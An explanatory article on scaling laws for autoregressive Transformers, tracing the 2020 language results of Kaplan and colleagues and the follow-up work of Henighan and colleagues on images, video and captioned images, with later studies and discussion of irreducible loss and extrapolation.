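# Scaling laws for images, video, mathematics and transfer learning, 2020 to 2021

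## Scaling laws and the language-model result of January 2020

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a neural network's performance from its size, the amount of data it trains on, or the amount of computation used to train it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them so that the function's outputs fit the data better. A developer can train a series of small, cheap networks, fit a scaling law to their results, and estimate how well a much larger one would perform before paying to train it.

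In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the prediction error of language models falls along a regular curve as the models grow. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. Over the next thirteen months, an overlapping group there looked for the same curve in images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems, and then in how much training on one kind of data helps a model learn another.

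### Predicting the next token

The networks in all this work are autoregressive Transformers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Transformer, a neural network design, in *Attention Is All You Need*. An autoregressive model produces a sequence one element at a time, using the earlier elements to predict the next. During training, the network receives the whole sequence at once, so the design blocks each position from using later ones. Otherwise, the network could copy the next element instead of predicting it.

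The elements of the sequence are called tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their English text averaged 1.4 tokens per word. The method applies to any data that a researcher can write as a sequence of symbols from a finite list, not only to text.

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with the words "So long and thanks for" and four possible next tokens. The model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The loss at this step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it was "that", the loss is 2.53.

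The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The average over many tokens is called the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.3 nats per token means that the model gave the right token a probability of about one in ten, as a geometric average, since e^2.3 is about 10. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

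No model can reduce the loss on ordinary text to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Suppose writers continued the phrase with the four words at exactly the toy frequencies. A perfect model would still average a loss of 1.21 nats, and a model that gave each word a probability of 0.25 would average 1.39. The 1.21 nats is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. The extra 0.17 or so is the second model's error, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's.

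### The formula

This split between what a model could still learn and what nobody could is built into the general law, which Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, write as

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

L is the loss, and x is one of three measures of scale: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, or the training compute C. L∞, α and x₀ are constants fitted to the data. L∞ is the irreducible loss, the value that the loss approaches as x grows without limit. The second term is the reducible loss, which falls as a power law in x. The exponent α sets how fast it falls, and x₀ is the scale at which it equals one nat. x₀ is the least meaningful of the three constants because it depends on how the researchers tokenized their data.

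Moving L∞ to the left and taking logarithms gives

log(L − L∞) = α log x₀ − α log x

which is a straight line with slope −α if both axes are logarithmic. Every tenfold increase in scale multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor, 10^−α. Made-up constants of L∞ = 2 and α = 0.1 show the effect:

| Scale | x₀ | 10 x₀ | 100 x₀ | 1,000 x₀ | 10,000 x₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss (nats) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
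| Total loss (nats) | 3.00 | 2.79 | 2.63 | 2.50 | 2.40 |

The reducible loss drops by 21% at every step and plots as a straight line. The total loss drops by 7% at the first step and 4% at the last, so its curve flattens towards the floor of 2.

Subtracting the floor from the loss gives a better measure of progress than the total loss. Kaplan and colleagues suggest imagining a string of random tokens added to every passage in the dataset. Every model's loss would rise by the same constant, so percentage gains in total loss would look smaller, even though the models had learned exactly as much as before. A small change in the distance from the floor could also accompany a large change in quality.

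Henighan and colleagues further interpret L∞ as an estimate of the entropy of the data, and the reducible loss as the model's remaining error. This interpretation depends on their stated assumption that an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data would model the data exactly. If it would not, L∞ also includes error that the architecture can never eliminate. L∞ must be fitted rather than observed directly, and this extra free constant makes it easier to get a straight line after subtraction. Such a line is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than a straight line in the raw loss, though it is stronger evidence when it covers a longer range of scale.

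The formula also leaves out the beginning of the curve. It gives an infinite loss as x shrinks to zero, which no real network has. In *Scaling laws literature review*, written for the research group Epoch, Villalobos (2023) says the loss typically starts at the level of random guessing, then follows a power law, and finally flattens at the irreducible loss.

Each version of the law assumes that the other two quantities are not limiting the model. The law for N assumes ample data and training until the loss stops improving. The law for D assumes a large model trained until the loss on held-out text stops falling. The law for C assumes the best model size for each compute budget. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the rule for choosing that size.

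Compute is estimated at about six arithmetic operations per parameter per training token. Two are for the forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction, and four are for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. Compute is measured in petaflop-days (PF-days), each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

### What the language experiments found

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. These counts exclude the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers. Excluding them puts nearly all the models on one curve, instead of different curves for different depths.

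The fitted exponents are small. In the table below, the last two columns follow from the exponents by arithmetic.

| What increases | Exponent | Range of the trend | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | six orders of magnitude | 84% of before | about 9,000-fold |
| Training data | 0.095 | over two orders of magnitude | 80% of before | about 1,500-fold |
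| Compute | 0.050 | eight orders of magnitude | 89% of before | about 1,000,000-fold |

By the size law, a model with a million parameters has a loss of about 4.0 nats per token, and one with 1.5 billion has a loss of about 2.3. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of one in 55 and one in ten for the correct token. The compute exponent includes a correction for runs that processed too many tokens at a time to be efficient, and is 0.057 without it.

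These are pure power laws, with no L∞ term. The raw loss followed a straight line on logarithmic axes, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end. They knew the line had to bend eventually, because the entropy of language is above zero, and they made a rough guess at where. Their efficient training runs used data that grew only slowly with compute, so at some point the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allows. The two lines cross at around 10,000 PF-days, a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token, though the compute and parameter figures could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction. From these two extrapolations, they conjectured that 1.7 nats might be roughly the entropy of English text per token.

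They also fitted size and data together:

L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^(a/b) + D₀/D]^b

Here a and b are the exponents for size and data, and N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants. The formula reduces to the size law when data is unlimited, because the second term vanishes, and to the data law when model size is unlimited, because the first term does. Between these limits, it describes how a shortage of either data or model size reduces the benefit of increasing the other. A model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty from having too little. The fit was good except on the smallest dataset, about 20 million tokens, where the models began to memorise their training text very early.

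Within the Transformer family, very little else mattered. At a fixed number of parameters, changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly, and a wide 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text step by step, matched Transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones. The choice of text hardly changed the trend. When the team tested their models on books, Wikipedia and general web pages without retraining them, the loss fell along with the loss on WebText2, staying a nearly constant amount above it.

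*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., May 2020) presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest model in the January experiments. GPT-3 and smaller models in the same family followed the compute trend for two more orders of magnitude, with only small deviations from the predicted line.

Henighan and colleagues later used the GPT-3 results to estimate the language exponents at 0.070 for model size and 0.048 for compute, close to the January values. They still could not extract a meaningful L∞ for text.

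### A fact about text, or about neural networks?

By mid-2020, the trend for language was long and straight, but nobody could explain it. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their laws, which made it hard to say when to trust them. They hoped for a theory that would underlie their formulas as statistical mechanics underlies thermodynamics. They thought it natural to conjecture that the same relations would hold for other kinds of data, and suggested testing this on images, audio and video. But they did not know which of their results came from the structure of language and which were universal.

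The January 2020 experiments could not show whether the regularity came from the data or from something that all large Transformers share. The curves for books and Wikipedia ran parallel, which shows that the law was not specific to one web scrape, but all of this data was text. Changing the network's width and depth made little difference, which suggests that the details of the network matter little, but this is consistent with either explanation. There was some older evidence from outside language. Villalobos recounts that Hestness and colleagues found power laws in dataset size in several domains in 2017. Nobody had yet trained one architecture on very different kinds of data and compared the curves for model size and compute.

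The source of the power law could matter to timelines, which are forecasts of when transformative AI or artificial general intelligence will arrive. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and artificial general intelligence means a system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. Forecasters can project the supply of compute from spending and chip prices, but they also need a way to estimate ability from compute. If the power law came from the statistics of text, it would provide that link only for language, and vision or mathematical reasoning might each need its own invention. If it came from the networks and the way they learn, the same method might work in all of these fields, and compute would be the main remaining constraint. Someone who had expected a series of separate breakthroughs would then have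 reason to shorten their timeline.

That inference has gaps. Even if the law is universal, improvement can require enormous amounts of compute. At the exponent for language, halving the loss takes a millionfold increase. The loss also measures how well a model predicts, which is not the same as how well it can do a job. Kaplan and colleagues noted this themselves, and added that a smooth decline in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. Optimism about scale was still common. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (February 2021), a workshop report, records that participants found it remarkable how much GPT-3 had gained merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

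Two OpenAI papers addressed the open question. In a paper published in October 2020, Henighan and colleagues tested whether Transformers follow the same form of law on images, video, captioned images and generated mathematics problems as they do on text. Seven of its nineteen authors had also worked on the January paper. In February 2021, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, which measures what a model carries over from pre-training, the first round of training on a large general dataset, to fine-tuning, a further round on a smaller dataset for the task at hand. Their test case was a move from English text to Python code. Kaplan, Henighan and McCandlish worked on all three papers, so agreement among the papers is not independent replication.

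## Images: predicting pixels at rising resolution

Images are a demanding test of whether the scaling laws found for language apply beyond text. A photograph has no natural first element, its neighbouring values largely repeat one another, and a single pixel carries almost no meaning. Researchers flatten the image into a sequence so that an autoregressive Transformer can predict it, usually in raster order, which runs left to right along each row from top to bottom. The model predicts each value from all the rows above it and the values to its left in the same row.

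Shortly before the scaling study, Chen, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained the architecture of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, to predict pixels without building in any knowledge of two-dimensional structure (*Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, 2020). The models, called image GPT, had between 76 million and 6.8 billion parameters. Transformers need a lot of computation to process long sequences, so the team shrank the pictures to at most 64 pixels a side and reduced each pixel to one of 512 colours.

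Linear probes then tested whether the networks had learned anything about objects. A linear probe freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on the numbers computed at one layer. The most useful layers were in the middle of the network. Probe accuracy rose as the loss on pixels fell, and larger models did better at equal loss. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, accuracy at 32×32 pixels was 41.9% with 76 million parameters, 54.5% with 455 million and 60.3% with 1.4 billion. The corresponding error rates lie close to a power law with an exponent of about 0.13, though three points are too few to establish one.

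### The images and their encodings

Henighan and colleagues, four of whom had worked on image GPT, used nearly the same models and training procedure to measure how the loss depends on scale. They trained on about 100 million images from YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr photographs, shrunk to 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32 pixels. They kept the red, green and blue values of each pixel as three separate tokens, each a whole number from 0 to 255. An image with R pixels on a side therefore becomes 3R² tokens, which is 192, 768 or 3,072 for the three sizes. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 256 values would have a loss of 5.55 nats per token.

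The team also used 64×64 images. As raw colour values these would take 12,288 tokens each, so the team first compressed them with a vector-quantised autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. Its encoder network turns the picture into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers) and replaces each vector with the index of the closest entry in a learned codebook. Its decoder network rebuilds an approximate picture from the indices. These indices, called VQ codes, were the Transformer's tokens. One version used a 16×16 grid and a codebook of 4,096 entries, so each code covers roughly a 4×4 patch of pixels, and the other used a 32×32 grid and 1,024 entries.

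The Transformers ranged from about 12,000 to 3.2 billion parameters, though the team did not train the largest size on every kind of data. Image models worked best when they were deep and thin, with a width-to-depth ratio between about 5 and 10, compared with about 100 for text. Each position could draw on only some of the earlier positions, which saved compute. The method was otherwise the same as for language.

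In the table below, the halving column follows from the exponents by arithmetic. The rest are the fitted values.

| Version | Tokens per image | Compute exponent | Compute increase that halves the reducible loss | L∞ per token (nats) | L∞ per image (nats) | Compute for a reducible loss of 1 nat per image (PF-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 pixels | 192 | 0.19 | about 40-fold | 3.13 | 602 | 1.9 × 10^3 |
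| 16×16 pixels | 768 | 0.16 | about 80-fold | 2.64 | 2,026 | 1.7 × 10^10 |
| 32×32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.10 | about 1,000-fold | 2.21 | 6,806 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 64×64, 16×16 codes | 256 | 0.11 | about 550-fold | 4.09 | 1,047 | 4.7 × 10^15 |
| 64×64, 32×32 codes | 1,024 | 0.12 | about 320-fold | 3.17 | 3,246 | 3.1 × 10^19 |

All five exponents are at least twice the language exponent of 0.048. For raw pixels, L∞ per token falls as resolution rises, presumably because adjacent pixels are more alike in a finer image. L∞ per image rises because there are more pixels to predict. The reducible loss followed a straight line on logarithmic axes even where it was far smaller than L∞. The exceptions were the smallest networks, with about 10,000 parameters, which did worse than the trend at resolutions above 8×8. Henighan and colleagues suspect that such networks cannot keep track of so many positions.

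In text, the loss per token falls as a power law with the token's position in the passage. Images do not follow this pattern. Their loss is highest at the first pixels and near the centre of the picture, where photographers tend to put the subject.

### How far the image fits can be extrapolated

The last column of the table gives the compute at which the fitted curve comes within one nat of its floor for a whole image. This is 1.9 × 10^3 PF-days at 8×8 and 2.7 × 10^26 at 32×32. The 8×8 figure may be an error, since the per-token fit in the same paper gives 1.9 × 10^4, while the other four rows match their per-token fits. Sixteen times as many pixels therefore require 22 or 23 orders of magnitude more compute, depending on which 8×8 figure is correct.

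For comparison, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the training compute of Llama 3 70B, a large language model from Meta, at 10^25 operations, or about 116,000 PF-days. That would be more than enough to reach the one-nat mark at 8×8, but it would fall short by a factor of about 150,000 at 16×16 and about 2 × 10^21 at 32×32.

The 32×32 figure is not a usable forecast. The largest model in the study, trained on 32×32 images for the minimum of 250,000 updates, would use about 22 PF-days, so the line would have to stay straight for another 25 orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the slope also changes the answer greatly. If the curve is fixed at 1 PF-day, changing the exponent from 0.100 to 0.105 lowers the answer to about 10^25 PF-days, and changing it to 0.095 raises the answer to nearly 10^28.

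The fit is far more useful for short extrapolations. It predicts, for example, that ten times more compute will cut the reducible loss at 32×32 by about 21%. But each fit applies to only one resolution. The exponent fell from 0.19 to 0.16 to 0.10 as the images grew, and no formula gives its value at the next size. The encoding also affects the compute required. Reaching one nat takes less compute for 64×64 images in VQ codes than for 32×32 images in raw pixels, presumably because the encoder has already removed fine detail. Henighan and colleagues suspected that the compute needed for a near-perfect model grows as a steep power law, or even exponentially, with resolution, but added that practical tasks should not require a perfect model.

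### Is the constant the entropy of the images?

The image curves visibly bend, unlike the curve for text. Henighan and colleagues interpreted L∞ as the entropy of the data and the reducible loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, and the bend let them estimate both.

On this reading, their model-size fits put a billion-parameter model about 4 nats per image from the true distribution at 8×8, about 28 nats at 16×16 and about 360 nats at 32×32. A gap of 4 nats means the model gives a typical real image about a fiftieth of the probability it should, which is why they describe billion-parameter models as nearly perfect at 8×8. At 360 nats, the probability is too low by a factor of more than 10^150.

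These figures still depend on the assumption that an unlimited Transformer would model the images exactly. As a consistency check, Henighan and colleagues also estimated the floor from how loss falls with dataset size. They got 599 nats at 8×8 and 2,013 at 16×16, compared with 602 and 2,023 from compute. The agreement is good evidence that the curves flatten near those values, but it cannot show why they flatten, because both estimates come from Transformers and would share any limitation of that architecture. The 3-nat difference at 8×8 is also almost as large as the estimated 4-nat gap between the billion-parameter models and a perfect model.

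A commenter raised this problem on gwern's 2020 LessWrong post about the paper, *"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling", Henighan et al 2020*, asking whether people could predict the data better than L∞. If they could, the constant would reflect a limit of the models rather than an irreducible loss. Otherwise, a large enough model on the same curve would outperform people. Henighan and colleagues report no human score for comparison. For pixels, such a test could only catch a large error, since people are poor at guessing whether a blue value is 143 or 147.

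Finzi and colleagues give the objection a mathematical form. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from true randomness. The string's true entropy is only the length of the seed, but they prove that the string is almost maximally unpredictable to any observer with a realistic compute budget. A fitted L∞ for such data would lie far above the true entropy, even if the curve followed a power law cleanly. Photographs are not pseudorandom strings, so this result does not prove that the image fits are wrong, but it does prove that a clean power-law fit is not enough to identify the entropy.

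The floor, L∞, also depends on how parameters and compute are counted. Finzi and colleagues refitted the image results using total parameters and total compute instead of counts that leave out the embeddings. At 32×32, L∞ rose from 2.21 to 2.30 nats per token. That is a difference of about 280 nats per image, comparable to the entire remaining error of a billion-parameter model. At 8×8 it hardly changed. Interpreting L∞ as the entropy of the images is therefore plausible at the smallest size, but at 32×32 it gives at best a rough estimate.

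Henighan and colleagues kept the models and training almost unchanged across the three pixel resolutions, but the exponent still fell by half. This result fits poorly with a suggestion from a commenter under *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes*, a later LessWrong post, that the constant describes the dataset while the exponent is more informative about the model and its training.

The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho doubted that the curve reveals much about images. In *Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli*, Cho (2020) considers estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. After N tosses, a fixed number of extra tosses improves the log loss by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. These diminishing returns appear without a neural network or images, so they might come from the loss function itself. Cho was almost certain that his derivation contained a mistake. Even if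 the idea is right, it does not explain the measured exponents. The excess loss for a coin falls as 1/N, an exponent of 1, while the data exponent for text was 0.095.

### Single images

Henighan and colleagues tested whether loss scaled smoothly on individual images, since a smooth average could hide some images that improve suddenly at one model size and others that do not improve at all. They measured every model's loss on each of 1,000 images from the 32×32 test set. For essentially every image, the loss followed its own power law plus a constant. The percentiles of the loss across the 1,000 images, from the 1st to the 99th, also followed this form.

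As models grew from 100,000 to 400 million parameters, the loss improved most on colourful scenes with people or crowds, and least on black-and-white pictures and plain backgrounds. The team also gave models the top half of a picture to complete, and the larger models' results looked more like photographs.

When the team tested the YFCC100M models on ImageNet pictures without retraining, the loss again followed a power law plus a constant, and it depended on model size only through the loss on YFCC100M. Language models had shown much the same pattern when tested on books and Wikipedia.

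### From predicting pixels to recognising objects

Henighan and colleagues tested whether a larger model is still worth training when loss is already close to its floor. They turned their 32×32 pixel models into classifiers for ImageNet pictures of the same size. To do this, they removed each network's output layer, averaged the last layer's activations over all pixels, and fed the result to a new single-layer classifier. Then they fine-tuned the whole network. For comparison, they trained identical networks from random starting values on the classification task alone.

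With pre-training, both the classification loss and the error rate fell as a pure power law in model size, with no clear floor in the range tested. The trend continued well beyond 10 million parameters, where the loss on pixels already seemed to be flattening. Larger pre-trained models also learned the new task faster. The networks trained from scratch overfitted, fitting the training pictures at the expense of new ones. Pre-training barely helped the smallest models, but its benefit became large as the models grew.

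Henighan and colleagues conclude that much of the meaningful content of an image lies in the "last few bits" above the floor. The size of the remaining error makes this less surprising. By their fit, going from 10 million to a billion parameters lowers the total loss at 32×32 from 2.41 to 2.32 nats per token, which looks flat on a graph. But the reducible loss per image falls from about 650 nats to 360, so the models were still learning a great deal. The improvement is hard to see in the total loss because the floor is 6,800 nats per image.

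Later measurements by Finzi and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained models of up to 160 million parameters on small greyscale images and estimated how much of the data's information the models could learn as reusable structure. More than 99% of the information was effectively noise for these models, mostly the exact values of individual pixels. Text contained far more learnable structure than images, and converting images to VQ codes raised the share of their information that was learnable.

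Henighan and colleagues also suggest that pre-training may simply act as a good regulariser, a constraint that keeps a large network from overfitting a small labelled dataset. That would account for the poor results of networks trained from scratch. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, but under either one, the loss on pixels at this resolution was a poor guide to when scaling would stop improving recognition. This is the most important image result for the wider argument about scale, because it connects the abstract loss to something a user might want.

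### Next-pixel training since 2020

Heavy compute use was the weak point of pixel prediction from the start. OpenAI's *Image GPT*, the company's account of the 2020 project, reports that training the 1.4-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. A model of similar quality trained with MoCo, a method designed for images, needed about 70. Even the 6.8-billion-parameter version reached only 72.0% on the ImageNet probe, against 76.5% for SimCLR, another method designed for images. OpenAI presented the work as a proof of concept and considered it too compute-intensive for practical use in vision.

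Yan, Liang and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to the question in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025). They trained Transformers of roughly 10 to 450 million parameters, along with deeper, shallower, wider and narrower variants, on JFT-300M, a dataset of 300 million images. They made 35 training runs at each of three resolutions (16×16, 32×32 and 64×64) and compared several model sizes at each compute budget to find the best one. This avoids a flaw they identify in the 2020 study, which used readings from the middle of long runs in place of complete shorter runs and so overstated the value of larger models.

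They found that scaling on pixels is still predictable. From runs of up to 7 × 10^19 operations, they forecast that a model trained with five times more compute would reach 46.39% on an ImageNet probe, and it reached 46.41%. They also had models complete the bottom halves of pictures, and scored the results by Fréchet distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones. They forecast a distance of 244 and measured 240. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data because they made the forecasts before training the model, though a factor of five is a small extrapolation.

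Models also learn inefficiently from pixels. At 32×32, the best use of compute was more than 400 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for language. The best balance between model size and training data also depended on the goal and the resolution. With 10^24 operations at 32×32, the projected optimum is about 4 billion images for classification and 16 billion for image completion. At 64×64, more of any extra compute is best spent on model size for both goals. A developer who tuned a model only for its loss on pixels would therefore choose a poor balance for generating images.

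Yan and colleagues project that next-pixel training at 64×64 would reach 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet with 10^24 operations, about 81 billion parameters and half a billion images. They expect this to become practical within five years, with compute rather than data as the bottleneck. The projection deserves more caution than the successful forecast because it uses almost 3,000 times the compute of the largest run they used to check their predictions. It also adds 11.1 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. That trend must flatten at some point, since it would otherwise pass 100% soon after 10^25 operations.

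A run of 10^24 operations is already possible, since Llama 3 70B took ten times as much compute, according to Finzi and colleagues. But Yan and colleagues note that two other methods, MAE and DINO, reach comparable accuracy with 2 to 5 × 10^20 operations, some 2,000 to 5,000 times fewer. MAE trains a network to fill in hidden patches of a picture, and DINO trains it to give consistent descriptions of different views of the same picture. A scaling law predicts how much a given method will improve with more compute, but a smooth curve doesn't show that the method is a good one.

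Image generation moved away from raw pixels too. Many systems use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Others still predict sequences, but of units more compact than pixels. *RAE-AR* (2026) lists varieties that predict the next token in raster order, a set of hidden tokens, the next finer scale, or the next band of spatial frequencies. Most use VQ codes, as two of the five 2020 encodings did, and some newer ones use continuous values.

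The next-scale method starts with a coarse version of the whole picture and adds detail at each step. *Next-Scale Prediction* (2025) reports that VAR, the model that introduced the method, beat strong diffusion models on several measures, and that the work won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The method saves more computation over raster order as resolution rises. *Visual Implicit Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) compares the two for a grid of n×n tokens when the model does not store earlier calculations for reuse. Raster order takes n² steps, each comparing up to n² tokens with one another, so its total computation grows as n^6. Next-scale prediction handles all the tokens of one scale together, and its total grows as n^4. Doubling the side of the grid therefore multiplies the computation by 64 in raster order and by 16 with next-scale prediction.

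For image recognition, researchers have kept the autoregressive approach but changed what the model predicts. In *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners* (2025), the network predicts embeddings (numerical summaries) of parts of the image instead of reconstructing pixels. Performance improves with model size, as it does for vision Transformers trained on labelled images.

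## Video and captioned images

Henighan and colleagues applied their image methods to data with more structure. Video adds an order in time, and captioned images combine images and text in one sequence.

### Video in half-second clips

Henighan and colleagues trained on about 700,000 web clips totalling about 100 hours. The average clip therefore lasts about half a second, roughly the length of 16 frames at 30 frames per second. They shrank each frame to 64×64 pixels and encoded it as 256 VQ codes, so a 16-frame sequence has 4,096 tokens. The dataset was so small that, at 128 clips per update, the minimum run of 250,000 updates would pass over it more than 40 times.

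The fitted laws, with loss in nats per token and compute in PF-days, are

L(N) = 1.01 + (N / 3.7 × 10^4)^−0.24

L(C) = 0.95 + (C / 2.2 × 10^−5)^−0.14

For video, ten times more parameters removes 42% of the reducible loss, and ten times more compute removes 28%. Still images in the same encoding improved more slowly, with exponents of 0.13 for parameters and 0.11 for compute. Video also had a lower irreducible loss, about 1 nat per token compared with about 4 for still images, presumably because most of a frame is already visible in the frame before it. The loss per frame falls with the frame's position as a power law plus a constant, much as the loss per token does in text.

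The smallest networks did not fit the trend, as was also the case with the larger images. These networks had about 12,000 parameters, or three for each position in the sequence.

Henighan and colleagues paid special attention to the last frame, because predicting it resembles continuing an existing video. They forecast that coming within a few nats of the floor on this frame would take about 10^13 parameters and 10^4 PF-days. These figures come from separate fits and do not describe a single training run. Under the paper's rule for model size, the best model for 10^4 PF-days would have about 2 × 10^11 parameters, some 50 times fewer. That compute is less than a tenth of what Llama 3 70B used, according to the figure Finzi and colleagues give. But 10^13 parameters is about 3,000 times the size of the largest network in the 2020 study, so the parameter forecast is a long extrapolation.

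This was also a very narrow test. The model was given 15 frames covering about half a second and had to predict the codes for one more small frame. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a generator copies most of the previous frame even if its internal representation of the scene is poor. Near-perfect prediction here would be weak evidence that a model could follow events for a minute. Henighan and colleagues report no downstream test for video, so they have no equivalent of the ImageNet result for images.

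### A larger video study in 2025

In *An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos*, Rajasegaran, Radosavovic and colleagues (2025) used a thousand times as much footage. Their collection held more than 100,000 hours of video, plus still images, and they trained on about a trillion tokens. They kept the format of 16 frames with 256 tokens each, but took only every fourth frame, so each sequence covered more time.

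To measure scaling, Rajasegaran and colleagues trained six video models with between 15 million and 1.9 billion parameters. The loss fell in proportion to C^−0.0378, where C is compute, compared with C^−0.048 for GPT-3. At these rates, ten times more compute lowers the total loss by 8% for video and 10% for language. They conclude that video models scale, but more slowly than language models, though they caution that the two laws are not directly comparable. They attribute the slower scaling to redundancy between frames and expect better tokenizers to help.

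The exponent of 0.0378 is not directly comparable with the 0.14 from 2020, because Rajasegaran and colleagues fitted the total loss, with no constant for the floor. A pure power law drawn through the 2020 curve between 0.001 and 1 PF-day would have an exponent of about 0.04, so the two studies may agree quite well. The missing constant also weakens the comparison with language models. If video models are closer to their floor, their total loss will flatten sooner, even if the reducible loss is falling quickly.

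The 2025 study did include downstream tests. On Kinetics-400, which tests action recognition in video, accuracy rose from 59.3% with 120 million parameters to 65.3% with 280 million and 74.4% with 1.1 billion. On a test of locating a ball that other objects might be hiding, the fine-tuned 280-million-parameter model scored 62.8% with 16 frames, against 55.2% for a network built for video recognition. By predicting the next token, the models had evidently learned to do more than copy. VideoMAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a video, still did better on Kinetics-400, at 79.8%.

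### What a caption tells a model about a picture

For captioned images, Henighan and colleagues joined a 32×32 image in raw colour values to a caption cut or padded to 128 tokens, for a total of 3,200 tokens per pair. Models that produced both images from captions and captions from images did poorly in early trials, so the team trained a separate set of models for each direction.

The loss on the pictures followed the usual form, with a floor of about 2.0 nats per token and model-size exponents of 0.15 and 0.16. The loss on the captions had no visible floor and fell very slowly, with exponents of 0.037 and 0.039, about half the exponent for ordinary text.

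A model can predict both images and captions well without learning how they are related. To measure how much of this relationship a model had learned, the team estimated mutual information, the amount by which knowing one lowers the loss on the other. For example, if a model's loss on a picture is 6,000 nats without the caption and 5,992 with it, the caption supplies 8 nats of information, which makes the actual picture about 3,000 times more probable under the model.

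The team compared the loss on a picture after its real caption with the loss after a blank one. A model trained only on captioned pictures may do badly after a blank caption simply because the input is unfamiliar, which would make the real caption look more useful than it is. The team therefore fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps on an even mixture of real and blank captions before measuring. Without this step, the estimate of the caption's usefulness was about twice as large. As a check, they trained other models from scratch with blank captions in 5% of the examples and got very similar results. For models that write captions, they blanked the pictures instead.

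"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" defines the infogain as the mutual information between an image and its caption, divided by the model's loss on the caption. This ratio is roughly the share of the caption's information that the model uses, so it should lie between 0 and 1.

Henighan and colleagues describe their largest text-to-image models as billion-parameter models, although the largest had 0.68 billion. These models extracted about 8 nats from an average caption, an infogain of about 10%, which implies that a caption holds about 80 nats. The image's loss is over 6,000 nats, so the 8 nats extracted from the caption are only about a thousandth of what the model must predict.

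Henighan and colleagues also used the 8 nats to estimate how many words a picture is worth. Their best captioning models had a loss of about 3.4 nats per word, so 8 nats comes to two or three words. This estimate is uncertain because the paper gives 8 nats for both text-to-image and captioning models, but also reports that text-to-image models have much higher mutual information. If the figure belongs to the text-to-image models, the word count for captioning models would be even lower. In either case, the result applies to 32×32 thumbnails and to captioning models with at most 0.16 billion parameters.

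The true mutual information between pictures and captions is the same in both directions, so a large difference between the two sets of models points to a limit in the models, at least in the weaker set. Henighan and colleagues suspect that extracting meaning from a picture takes more processing than extracting it from text.

### Smooth but very slow gains

Mutual information and infogain both grew with model size roughly as

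λ log(N / N_c)

where λ and N_c are fitted constants that differ between the two directions. Under this law, each tenfold increase in parameters adds the same fixed amount. Henighan and colleagues forecast that text-to-image models would reach an infogain of 20% at about 3 trillion parameters. Going from 10% to 20% thus takes 3,000 times more parameters, and each tenfold increase adds only about 3 percentage points. If the trend continued, 30% would take another factor of 3,000, or about 10^16 parameters. For captioning models, even 20% was far out of reach.

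The figure is unlikely to reach 100%, because much of the text in these captions has little to do with the picture. Even when it is well below that, a developer could predict the gain from a model ten times larger quite accurately and still decide that the gain was not worth paying for.

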